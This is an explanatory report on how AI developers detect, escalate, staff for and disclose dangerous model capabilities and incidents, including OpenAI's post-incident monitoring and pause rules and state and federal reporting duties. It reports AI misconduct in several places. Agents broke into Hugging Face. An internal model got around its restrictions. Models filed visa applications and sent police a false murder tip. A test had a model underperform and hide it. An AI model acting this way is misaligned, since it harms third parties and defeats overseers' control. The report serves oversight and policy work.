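METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. According to The Decoder, investigators would mainly ask what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training produced them. Investigating the staff's decisions would be just as useful here, because people had looked into the agents' activity twice before the break-in.

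### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It had also put stronger barriers around code that models write and run, and cut riskier work off from the internet. Much of the work on Astra was still paused.

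According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described stronger safeguards as a response to both the incident and Astra's capabilities.

OpenAI will also rewrite its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Much of the original dates from December 2023, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. OpenAI wants the new version to cover training as well as release. The broader scope would fit this case better, since the model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

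OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the change that matters most for handovers. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The pause currently depends on people answering the page, although eWeek describes it as an immediate halt. OpenAI is working on a system to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

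The rule reverses the burden of proof, so staff now need a reason to continue. If they had applied it to the alert on 19 July, they would have paused the tests by about 12:35, two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. It might also have helped on 27 June, because staff had established that the activity was real. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and someone might have classed a network scan during a hacking test as routine.

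OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor by studying this incident, so catching it is a fairly easy test. The monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% on top of what the monitored work uses.

The company is adding rules to its incident plan about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. It is also building a tool to find and halt every test of a given type.

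An earlier OpenAI case is a good template for the return path. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model that got around its restrictions while working on long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. The newsletter objects that the model still tries to break the rules and only gets caught more often. That criticism of the repair is fair, but a reports team can make it only if someone has rerun the original failure and sent back the results.

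### Pressure from state officials

On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states. Alabama, one of those states, opened an investigation later that month. According to Insurance Journal, the investigation raised concerns about how AI companies control their powerful systems.

OpenAI says that the incident "should never have occurred" and was a "warning shot". It also says that no customer data was affected and that it had deliberately turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and very persistent models.

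The alerts of 27 June and 5 July make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen trouble. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. But someone who foresaw that agents might misuse a package store would not necessarily have foreseen that hundreds of them would attack another company.

### Drills

A crisis exercise tests whether people can carry out the plan. The organisers invent a finding, give it to the reports team without warning and time each step until someone has restricted the model and confirmed that the restriction works. They can make it more realistic by declaring an executive unreachable or by having a product manager ask for an exemption.

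The events at OpenAI over the summer suggest several exercises. One would give the alert of 27 June to staff who don't know what happened next, to see whether they stop the test. In another, the security team would have to shut down every copy of one family of models, then search for any it had missed. The organisers should hold some exercises at weekends, because the June alert came on a Saturday and those of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays.

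Drills can also expose problems with tools. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff switched to a model with public weights, which they could run on their own computers, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. The company now advises others to choose and check such a model before they need it. An exercise with realistic logs would have revealed the problem before the attack.

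One successful drill is weak evidence that a team hands over findings reliably. A team that would fail one handover in five still has about a 41% chance of passing four drills in a row. It is therefore useful to supplement a large annual drill with short, frequent exercises on single steps, such as an unannounced phone call at 3 a.m.

Developers have promised exercises of this kind. OpenAI's original 2023 framework recommended safety drills at least once a year. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy promised exercises for incidents such as a pause in training, a security breach involving the model's files or a severe jailbreak. OpenAI's August 2026 plan includes regular automated attacks on its own networks and checks on its alarms, but it doesn't mention rehearsals for the staff who respond to those alarms.

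## Telling governments and others outside the company

Developers often need outside help to deal with a dangerous capability, and anyone they tell could leak what they learn. If each organisation that knows the details has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month is 18% with 10 organisations and 87% with 100.

The company should therefore start with the few organisations that can do the most, and tell each only what it needs to know. The table applies this to the earlier hypothetical case of an unreleased model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in networking software.

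| When | Who | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | A government agency with the right experts | Check the finding, look for signs that someone is already using the flaws, warn others | Nearly everything |
| First day | The makers of the affected software | Write repairs | The flaws in their own products |
| First week | Other AI developers | Test their own models, tighten safeguards | The kind of capability and how to test for it, but no working attacks |
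| When repairs are ready | Hospitals, power companies and other large users | Install the repairs | What to install and how soon |
| Once most large users have installed them | The public | Protect their own devices, judge how the company behaved | What the model can do and, eventually, how |

If the finder is an outsider, the company should stay in touch throughout.

The order of notification should change if criminals are already using the flaws, because secrecy protects very little at that point and users need a warning even before a repair exists. In biology, companies that make custom DNA take the place of software makers, because they can change how they screen orders.

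### What the law requires

Three sets of rules cover reports of serious incidents: California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Rules | What triggers a report | To whom | By when | Force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's files, or after the developer loses control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | California's Office of Emergency Services. If lives are in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
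| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Largely the same events as in California | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | A model's involvement in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death, or serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | First report within 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms | Voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" |

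Finding a dangerous capability is not by itself an incident under any of these rules. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but a developer has to report it as an incident only once it has led to harm. The virologist's hypothetical report describes no harm, so the developer wouldn't have to report an incident. OpenAI's discovery that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities wouldn't have counted as an incident either.

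California's deception rule is the main exception, because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. A developer would probably have to report a model that hid its hacking skills from monitoring during ordinary work. But the rule excludes tests designed to bring out deception, so it wouldn't cover the experiment in which OpenAI told Astra to underperform and hide it.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader and would have covered some events that only increased the risk of harm, such as the theft of a model's files. But it still required an event of some kind, so a high score on a virology test would not have been enough. California's law also became narrower before it passed. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it.

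In Europe, the authorities are more likely to learn of a capability from a separate report on the model. Companies that sign the Code give the AI Office this report for each of their most capable models by the time they release it, and must update it if they learn something that seriously undermines their risk assessment. California also has slower routes. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

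A reports team can therefore usually choose whom to tell in the first days after it confirms a capability, but the company can't keep the finding from regulators indefinitely. The team also needs to notice if a capability report turns into an incident. Once New York's law is in force, if the team finds good evidence at 5 p.m. on a Friday that a model has deceived the company's monitors, the report would be due by 5 p.m. on Monday.

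Companies have begun to write these duties into their own procedures. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how its practices, including incident response, fit the California and EU rules.

In November, California published recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet binding.

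### What the federal government asks for, and what it can order

The main federal arrangement for telling the government about a capability before release is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secret communications and intercepts foreign ones, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify.

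The order rules out using this framework to create a compulsory licence for new models. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of access, but PPC Land reports that the White House shelved it after industry objected.

The same order told agencies to set up a clearinghouse that finds and checks software flaws and coordinates repairs, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies. The clearinghouse could be a good place to report flaws that a model discovers, but it is less suited to findings about what the model can do, and no use for findings about biological viruses.

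On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and that Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone.

The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) says the directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon. A person close to Anthropic told the newspaper that the company had 90 minutes to comply and hadn't received the detailed concerns beforehand. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* says Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before its release. Testing a model with the government therefore doesn't guarantee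 that a developer will see an outsider's evidence before the government acts on it.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the June framework is voluntary only in name. Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to set the conditions and let courts review the decision. It is right that companies are under pressure to comply, since few would refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. A reports team still benefits from knowing which requests the company could legally decline.

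### The visa applications

In October the government went further and told companies to report incidents. Anthropic had discovered in late September that one of its models had submitted US visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model sent one application in May and 19 in August. Officials said the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

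Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October. The next day the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. They wrote that this process "is not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation".

Their statement cites no law that creates such a duty and names no penalty, though it mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The directive is probably not legally binding by itself, but the June export controls give companies a good reason to comply.

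The visa applications probably wouldn't have triggered a report under any of the rules in the table. They caused no deaths, injuries or serious damage and involved no break-in, and the model was deceiving the State Department rather than Anthropic. The October directive therefore covers incidents that the other rules miss. But it concerns what models have done, so a company that finds a dangerous capability in a controlled test still has no clear instruction to report it.

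That may change. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, will build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. The task force's first formal meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

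### Giving defenders Claude Mythos Preview first

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the clearest example of a developer giving defenders a head start. The model could find serious flaws in widely used operating systems, and Anthropic decided to give selected organisations access for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than release it to the public. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which together maintain or support a large share of the world's software.

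Anthropic told the public that the capability existed but withheld the model. Since attackers now knew about the capability, the plan depended, by the logic of O'Brien and colleagues' proposal, on keeping them from getting this model and on nobody else building a similar one too soon.

The public version, Fable 5, came out on 9 June with added cyber safeguards, giving the partners a head start of about two months. That was enough time to find thousands of flaws, but not necessarily to repair them. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by PPC Land, notes that finding flaws is often easier than getting repairs installed. Volunteer software projects, school districts and water plants have particular trouble keeping up. He also points to research showing that models with public weights can reproduce some of Mythos's methods for finding flaws, so the real head start may have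 been shorter.

Anthropic also had to decide which defenders to leave out. The European Commission did not confirm an agreement on access until 1 June. According to PPC Land, Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed permission from the US government, which generally opposed sharing the model with other countries' governments. European hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so delays in giving their governments access could leave them less prepared.

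### The weaknesses in cryptography

In the December disclosure, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld much more. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

The public learned about the findings in stages:

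- On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Separately, the NSA urged the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to resist future quantum computers.
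- The same day, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting a faster move, as Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports.
- On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had made the discoveries.

The companies said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and they did not name the affected algorithms. They said the findings don't affect the new US post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

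Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview had helped find improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other researchers could study the published work with almost no benefit to criminals. The December findings concern cryptography that is in use, which explains most of the difference in openness.

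### How much to keep secret

The case for secrecy is strong when a repair takes years. A software company can sometimes fix a faulty program overnight, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing websites, bank systems, phones and equipment that nobody has updated for a decade. Suppose the change takes 18 months and a hostile state would take nine months to find the weakness on its own. Publishing the weakness today would expose systems to attack for up to 18 months. Keeping it secret during the change would cut that to nine months, and systems updated in the first nine months would not be exposed.

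Secrecy also makes defenders' work harder. For example, a bank might have 1,000 systems, 100 of which use the affected algorithm. If it knew the algorithm's name, it could start with those 100. Without the name, it has to guess or treat all 1,000 as equally urgent.

People also guess at what they haven't been told. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a post by a privacy and security researcher, describes several conflicting hints that circulated within days. The head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the weaknesses affected both RSA and elliptic curves, the main methods used to secure the web. A former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings. Another expert looked at which algorithms the NSA had told people to remove and inferred that the problem might lie in widely used 256-bit elliptic curves.

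That inference may be wrong, but it shows how hard it is to give useful advice without revealing what prompted it. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), the guidance told operators of sensitive systems to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. A company planning a partial disclosure should ask someone who doesn't know the secret to try to work it out from the draft.

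Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed switch to new encryption algorithms that takes important systems offline. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Companies and agencies could reduce the confusion by saying which systems to change first, even if they won't say why.

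Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and had kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did. Still, an agency that both breaks and protects codes has mixed motives when a company tells it about a new weakness. A company could reduce the risk by also telling a civilian agency that can protect the information.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports keeping some discoveries confidential while defenders prepare, but she objects to the idea that researchers should slow down (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Slowing legitimate research would therefore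 leave defenders less informed without stopping their adversaries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

In the example above, a pause by American companies would change the nine months only if the hostile state expected to steal their results or learn from their models, rather than work independently. So Goldwasser's argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and the companies can keep their findings secure. If the companies are years ahead and their security is poor, continuing the research could give attackers something they would otherwise lack.

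The joint statement cites Goldwasser in support, but the companies' new safeguards may cause some of the harm she warns about. A model that refuses to help attack widely used cryptography will also refuse a university researcher who wants to test it. Giving vetted researchers access would help if the company doesn't take months to vet them.

### Telling rival developers

If one company's model has a dangerous capability, its rivals' models may have it too, or may soon develop it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn each other under their 2025 agreement. In the networking example, the company could tell other members what kind of flaw its model finds and share the test that revealed the ability, without disclosing the specific flaws or its training methods. The other members could run the test on their own models that week.

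Companies have reason to hesitate before warning each other, because competitors can infer from a warning roughly how good an unreleased model is. Competition law may also be a problem if rivals agree on when to release their products, so it is probably safer for each company to share the evidence of danger and then decide about release on its own. Warnings also reach only members, so a developer outside the Forum could release a model with the same capability without hearing the warning.

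Anthropic and OpenAI showed in December that fierce competitors can at least coordinate an announcement. Their joint statement doesn't mention the Forum, and each company had found its weaknesses separately. An earlier warning from one to the other might have saved time, but more people would have known about the weaknesses.

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that developers share much earlier signs. A precursory capability is a skill a model must have before it can do something more dangerous. Apollo, which tests AI models, would arrange these skills in zones according to how close they are to a catastrophe. A developer would report each one as soon as it appeared, before releasing the model. The reports would go to government AI safety institutes. The institutes would guard the information more closely as the danger grew, and would alert other institutes whose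 security was good enough. Apollo suggests that the Forum guide developers towards an initial agreement on which skills to include.

On the virology test described earlier, successive versions of a model scored 22, 26, 30, 34, 38 and 42. If 30 counted as an early sign and a new version came out every two months, the government would hear about the problem six months before a version scored 42. This would give it time to recruit specialists and improve the screening of DNA orders.

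Choosing which skills to report is hard. A model has to be able to read scientific papers before it can help design a virus, but every leading model can already read them, so reporting that skill would give no useful warning. Even a rarer skill may never lead to anything dangerous. Apollo lists early signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, but offers the list only as an illustration. Developers could start with the few bottlenecks in their existing threat models, such as fixing failed experiments, and add others if the first reports prove useful.

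## Which people the team needs, and how many

Reading a report emailed by a stranger, rerunning a test on a model and briefing a government agency take very different skills, and few people have all of them. Developers say little about who does this work, but their job listings describe many of the roles. A listing shows what a company is looking for, but the company may already have filled the role or may never fill it.

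### What each person does

The virologist's hypothetical report would first reach an intake coordinator, who acknowledges it, asks for anything missing and gives it to a named colleague. The job takes persistence more than expertise. Anthropic says researchers can also raise concerns informally, outside its formal reporting channels. A coordinator would also need to collect those concerns and notice when the same finding arrives through two channels. Without a coordinator, a concern that the virologist mentions to an engineer at a conference may never reach the team.

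An evaluation engineer then repeats the virologist's test and builds harder ones. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* advertises for someone to lead the design of the company's model-testing platform. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* combines the work with designing safeguards, and includes building tests with internal or external experts. If no engineer is available, a biologist might try the questions on the public website, get a refusal and wrongly conclude that the model can't answer them.

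The engineer can confirm that the model scored 41 out of 60, but a threat modeller has to explain whether that score means an attack is more likely. Without a threat modeller, a company tends to test whatever is easiest to test. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* role covers every kind of misuse as well as loss of control, meaning a model that acts against its developer's wishes and can't easily be stopped. The person in this post checks that the company's tests cover the severe risks, and explains to colleagues why an expensive safeguard is worth having.

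The comparable post at Google DeepMind, listed as *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind*, is more senior. The person in it leads a team, helps judge whether safeguards have reduced a risk enough, and represents the risk assessment programme in launch decisions. The company accepts a doctorate in philosophy or economics as well as in science.

Subject specialists are the least interchangeable members of the team. A virologist may know very little about nerve agents, and a confident opinion from the wrong expert can lead the team to close a true report. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent dangerous uses of its models. A spokesperson said the job titles name the exact harm to help recruit the right candidates.

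Anthropic's job advertisement *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) calls for knowledge of hacking techniques and experience reviewing large volumes of content. Its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Bio Harms* calls for a biology-related degree or experience and puts the analyst in charge of triage and escalation in that subject. The company has advertised similar posts for chemical and nuclear harms. Its *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* calls for deep expertise in defence against chemical or biological weapons.

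Most of these posts are about misuse, however. The analysts probably know enough to help with capability reports, but counting all of them as members of the reports team would be a mistake.

Loss of control requires another kind of specialist. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) calls for a computing degree or equivalent experience, and two years of engineering work. The specialist has to recognise when an AI agent is working around its restrictions, which a chemistry background doesn't particularly prepare someone to do.

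A data scientist measures the team's mistakes. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* studies the harmful requests that safeguards miss and the harmless ones they block, and tracks how these errors change over time. A reports team needs the same skills to estimate how many real reports its screening rejects, since the count of confirmed reports leaves them out.

None of these listings is for an incident lead, who runs the response once the team confirms something urgent. The lead decides who joins the call, records what people agree to do and follows up with anyone who hasn't done their part. The lead shouldn't also analyse the model, because someone absorbed in transcripts can easily forget to ask whether security has cut off the network.

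Finally, the team needs a lawyer who can tell when a finding becomes a reportable incident, and a government liaison whom agencies already know. Without an existing relationship, the company may have to make its first call about a dangerous model to a general enquiries line. Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) is based in Washington, which would suit the liaison job.

Some liaison staff need a security clearance (official permission to see classified information) so that an agency can tell them why it is worried about a model. The executive who decides on the launch needs one too. Otherwise, the liaison may return from a classified briefing unable to explain why the launch should wait. Clearances can take many months, so the company has to apply well before it needs them.

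### What the jobs pay

| Post | Company | Experience sought | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | OpenAI | Significant experience in a high-stakes field, preferably including cybersecurity | $347,000–$400,000 |
| Researcher who builds tests and safeguards | OpenAI | At least two years in AI safety and four in research engineering | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Threat modeller | OpenAI | Deep experience of threat modelling, risk analysis or similar work | $325,000 |
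| Cyber analyst | Anthropic | Hacking techniques, content review, data analysis | $285,000–$330,000 |
| Risk modelling lead | Google DeepMind | Doctorate or equivalent, and three years in AI safety or governance | $207,000–$300,000, plus a 20% bonus target |
| Loss-of-control researcher | Google DeepMind | Two years in engineering | $174,000–$253,000 |

Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026) offers the same base pay as the loss-of-control post, plus a 15% bonus target, but asks for five years' experience with deep learning or large models. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) both offer $245,000 to $285,000. Axios reported that OpenAI was advertising for a researcher in biological and chemical risks at $295,000 to $445,000.

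The figures are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind also offer shares, which can be worth a great deal. Even so, a team like this appears to be expensive to staff.

### How large the teams are

None of the leading developers has published the size of its reports team. The available figures are for other groups, and most are second-hand.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities, had grown to 11 people when Schechner profiled it for The Wall Street Journal in 2024. 1440, a news and reference digest, cites Fortune as saying the team has about 15 researchers. *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, an Anthropic job listing that describes the team's plans for 2026, calls it "small, focused" but gives no number. Receiving other people's reports would add to the team's own testing work.

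Estimates for safety staff as a whole are much less certain. In the column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) concluded from a self-described rough estimate that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the count at about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, and says nobody has disclosed the method.

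Published counts of safety staff probably include different jobs. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, and Anthropic told Axios four months after Olson's column that it employs "hundreds". If that means at least 200, those two companies alone would have more than Olson's total of 373. Either they hired very quickly or Anthropic was counting analysts whom Olson left out. Neither company's figure measures how many people would be free to look at the virologist's report.

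### Working out a headcount

A company can instead estimate the size of the team from its workload. Suppose it receives 600 reports a year. Every report takes an hour to read and sort, 120 need another 10 hours of checking, and 30 need a further 150 hours of full validation.

- Sorting: 600 × 1 = 600 hours
- First checks: 120 × 10 = 1,200 hours
- Full validation: 30 × 150 = 4,500 hours
- Total: 6,300 hours

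Suppose also that each person works 42 weeks a year, after holidays, illness and training, and spends 25 hours a week on reports. The rest of their working time goes to meetings, drills and building tools. Each person then has 1,050 hours a year for reports, so 6,300 hours of work requires 6,300 / 1,050 = 6 people.

These inputs are invented, but they show that staffing needs depend more on how many reports require full validation than on how many arrive. Full validation takes 71% of the hours. Just 10 more reports that needed it would require nearly one and a half more people, while 600 more that could be dismissed after an hour's reading each would require only about half a person.

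### Why six people are too few

Six people would have exactly as many hours as the work requires. They would fall behind whenever several reports arrived together, and they would have no quiet weeks to catch up.

In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, delays grow quickly as staff get busier. The model assumes that one person handles one report at a time, that reports arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. If the person is busy for a fraction *b* of the time, the average wait before work starts is *b* / (1 − *b*) times the average handling time. That is about 2.3 times if the person is busy 70% of the time, and 9 times at 90%.

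| Share of time busy | Average wait with one specialist | Average wait with two who share a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 × handling time | 0.3 × handling time |
| 70% | 2.3 × | 1.0 × |
| 90% | 9.0 × | 4.3 × |
| 95% | 19 × | 9.3 × |

If a biologist spends three working days on an average report and is busy 90% of the time, a new report waits 27 working days. The company needs more biologists, even though a manager might take this one's idle half day each week as a sign of overstaffing.

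To keep everyone's workload near 70%, the company needs about nine people (6 / 0.7) rather than six. The table also shows the value of a second specialist in each subject. Two people who can do each other's work have much shorter queues than two who can't, even though they are just as busy.

Putting urgent reports first greatly shortens their wait, as long as most reports aren't marked urgent. Suppose a tenth of the biologist's work is urgent, urgent reports take no longer than others, and the biologist interrupts other work to handle them. Even if the biologist is busy 90% of the time, an urgent report waits on average only a tenth of the handling time, while the others wait 10 times the handling time, up from 9 without the priority system. But if people mark two thirds of the work as urgent, urgent reports wait 1.5 times the handling time.

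### Reports after a release

Reports tend to cluster after a release, because many people start testing a model on the day it comes out. Suppose the company releases a model every 13 weeks, and half of the year's work arrives during the two-week periods after releases. The team then gets about 394 hours of new work a week during those periods and 72 hours a week the rest of the year.

Six people can do about 121 hours of work a week on average over the year. They would finish a release with a backlog of about 545 hours and take 11 weeks to clear it, just in time for the next release. Nine people would clear their backlog in about four weeks, but even they would be badly overloaded for the first two weeks, when a dangerous capability is newly available to the public.

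Hiring enough permanent staff for the two-week peak around each release would leave most of them idle for the rest of the quarter. Because the company chooses its release dates, it can instead arrange in advance to borrow people for those weeks. It can also ban holidays during the peak, though doing this four times a year may lead people to quit.

### Nights and weekends

Someone must also be able to respond at night. The company can staff a night shift or have someone on call.

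Staffing one seat around the clock takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and a person who works 40 hours a week for 42 weeks covers 1,680 of them. At the rate OpenAI reported for its monitor in March, about seven alerts a day, the person on an eight-hour night shift would see about two. That would be a poor use of a specialist's time, and few good specialists would take the job.

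An on-call rota uses people who mostly do other work. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), which describes how its engineers keep its services running, recommends at least eight people for a team in one place. With one person on call each week and another as backup, each person is on duty one week in four. The handbook also sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because handling each one, including the follow-up, takes about six hours.

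For teams in two time zones, the handbook suggests at least six people in each place, so that nobody has to cover the night. A company with a single office can't avoid night duty, but Google DeepMind may be able to, since it advertises its risk assessment post in London, New York and San Francisco.

Applying the one-site rule separately to cyber, biology, chemistry and loss of control would take 32 people, eight for each. Separate rotas aren't necessary, because temporary restrictions, such as cutting off a model's internet access, don't require a subject specialist. Security staff on night duty can apply them, and one rota of eight incident leads, drawn from the whole team, can manage what follows. Specialists can be on a phone list, with at least two names for each subject.

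Anthropic seems to rely partly on calling staff in outside normal hours. It tells applicants for the cyber post that they may have to respond to escalations at weekends and on holidays, and the nuclear post includes on-call duties.

If the phone list has two biologists and each answers a night call 70% of the time, nobody answers 9% of the time. This is acceptable if the restriction is already in place and the biologist's job is to say whether it can be lifted, but not if the restriction has to wait for the biologist.

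### The estimate for a government office

The only direct estimate of the staff needed to handle capability reports is for a government office. O'Brien and colleagues proposed 15 full-time staff and a first-year budget of about $8 million to handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 15 staff at $400,000 each | $6.0 million |
| Technology | $1.5 million |
| Meetings and outreach | $0.3 million |
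| Training | $0.2 million |

That works out to between 7 and 67 reports per person, or between $8,000 and $80,000 per report. The range is wide because the number of staff stays the same whether the office receives few reports or many. O'Brien and colleagues adapted the budget of CISA's vulnerability management function to an office of 15, so they assumed the number of staff rather than calculating it from the number of reports.

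A company would probably need a different number of people. The office would leave validation to other agencies, whereas a company has to do most of it itself, and validation is 71% of the work in the example above. But a company doesn't have to organise a dozen agencies or reassure its competitors about trade secrets. The estimate is better evidence about cost than about team size, since $400,000 per person is close to the salaries that developers now advertise, though shares and other benefits would raise the cost for a company.

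### Dedicated staff or borrowed experts

Nine people can handle the example's average workload, but they can't include two full-time specialists in every subject. Suppose 15 of the 30 full validations are about cyber capabilities, 8 about biology, 4 about loss of control and 3 about chemistry, and each takes 60 hours of a specialist's time. The cyber reports would take 900 hours a year, which is most of one person's time, while the chemistry reports would take 180 hours, or about one sixth of a chemist's time.

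One possible team is below. The first five rows make up the nine people who handle reports.

| Role | Full-time | Borrowed when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intake coordinator | 2 | – |
| Evaluation engineer | 3 | Engineers from the training team, after releases |
| Threat modeller | 1 | – |
| Cyber specialist | 2 | Security staff |
| Biology specialist | 1 | A biologist from the safeguards team, and an outside laboratory |
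| Data scientist | 1 | – |
| Incident lead | 1 | Seven trained deputies for the rota |
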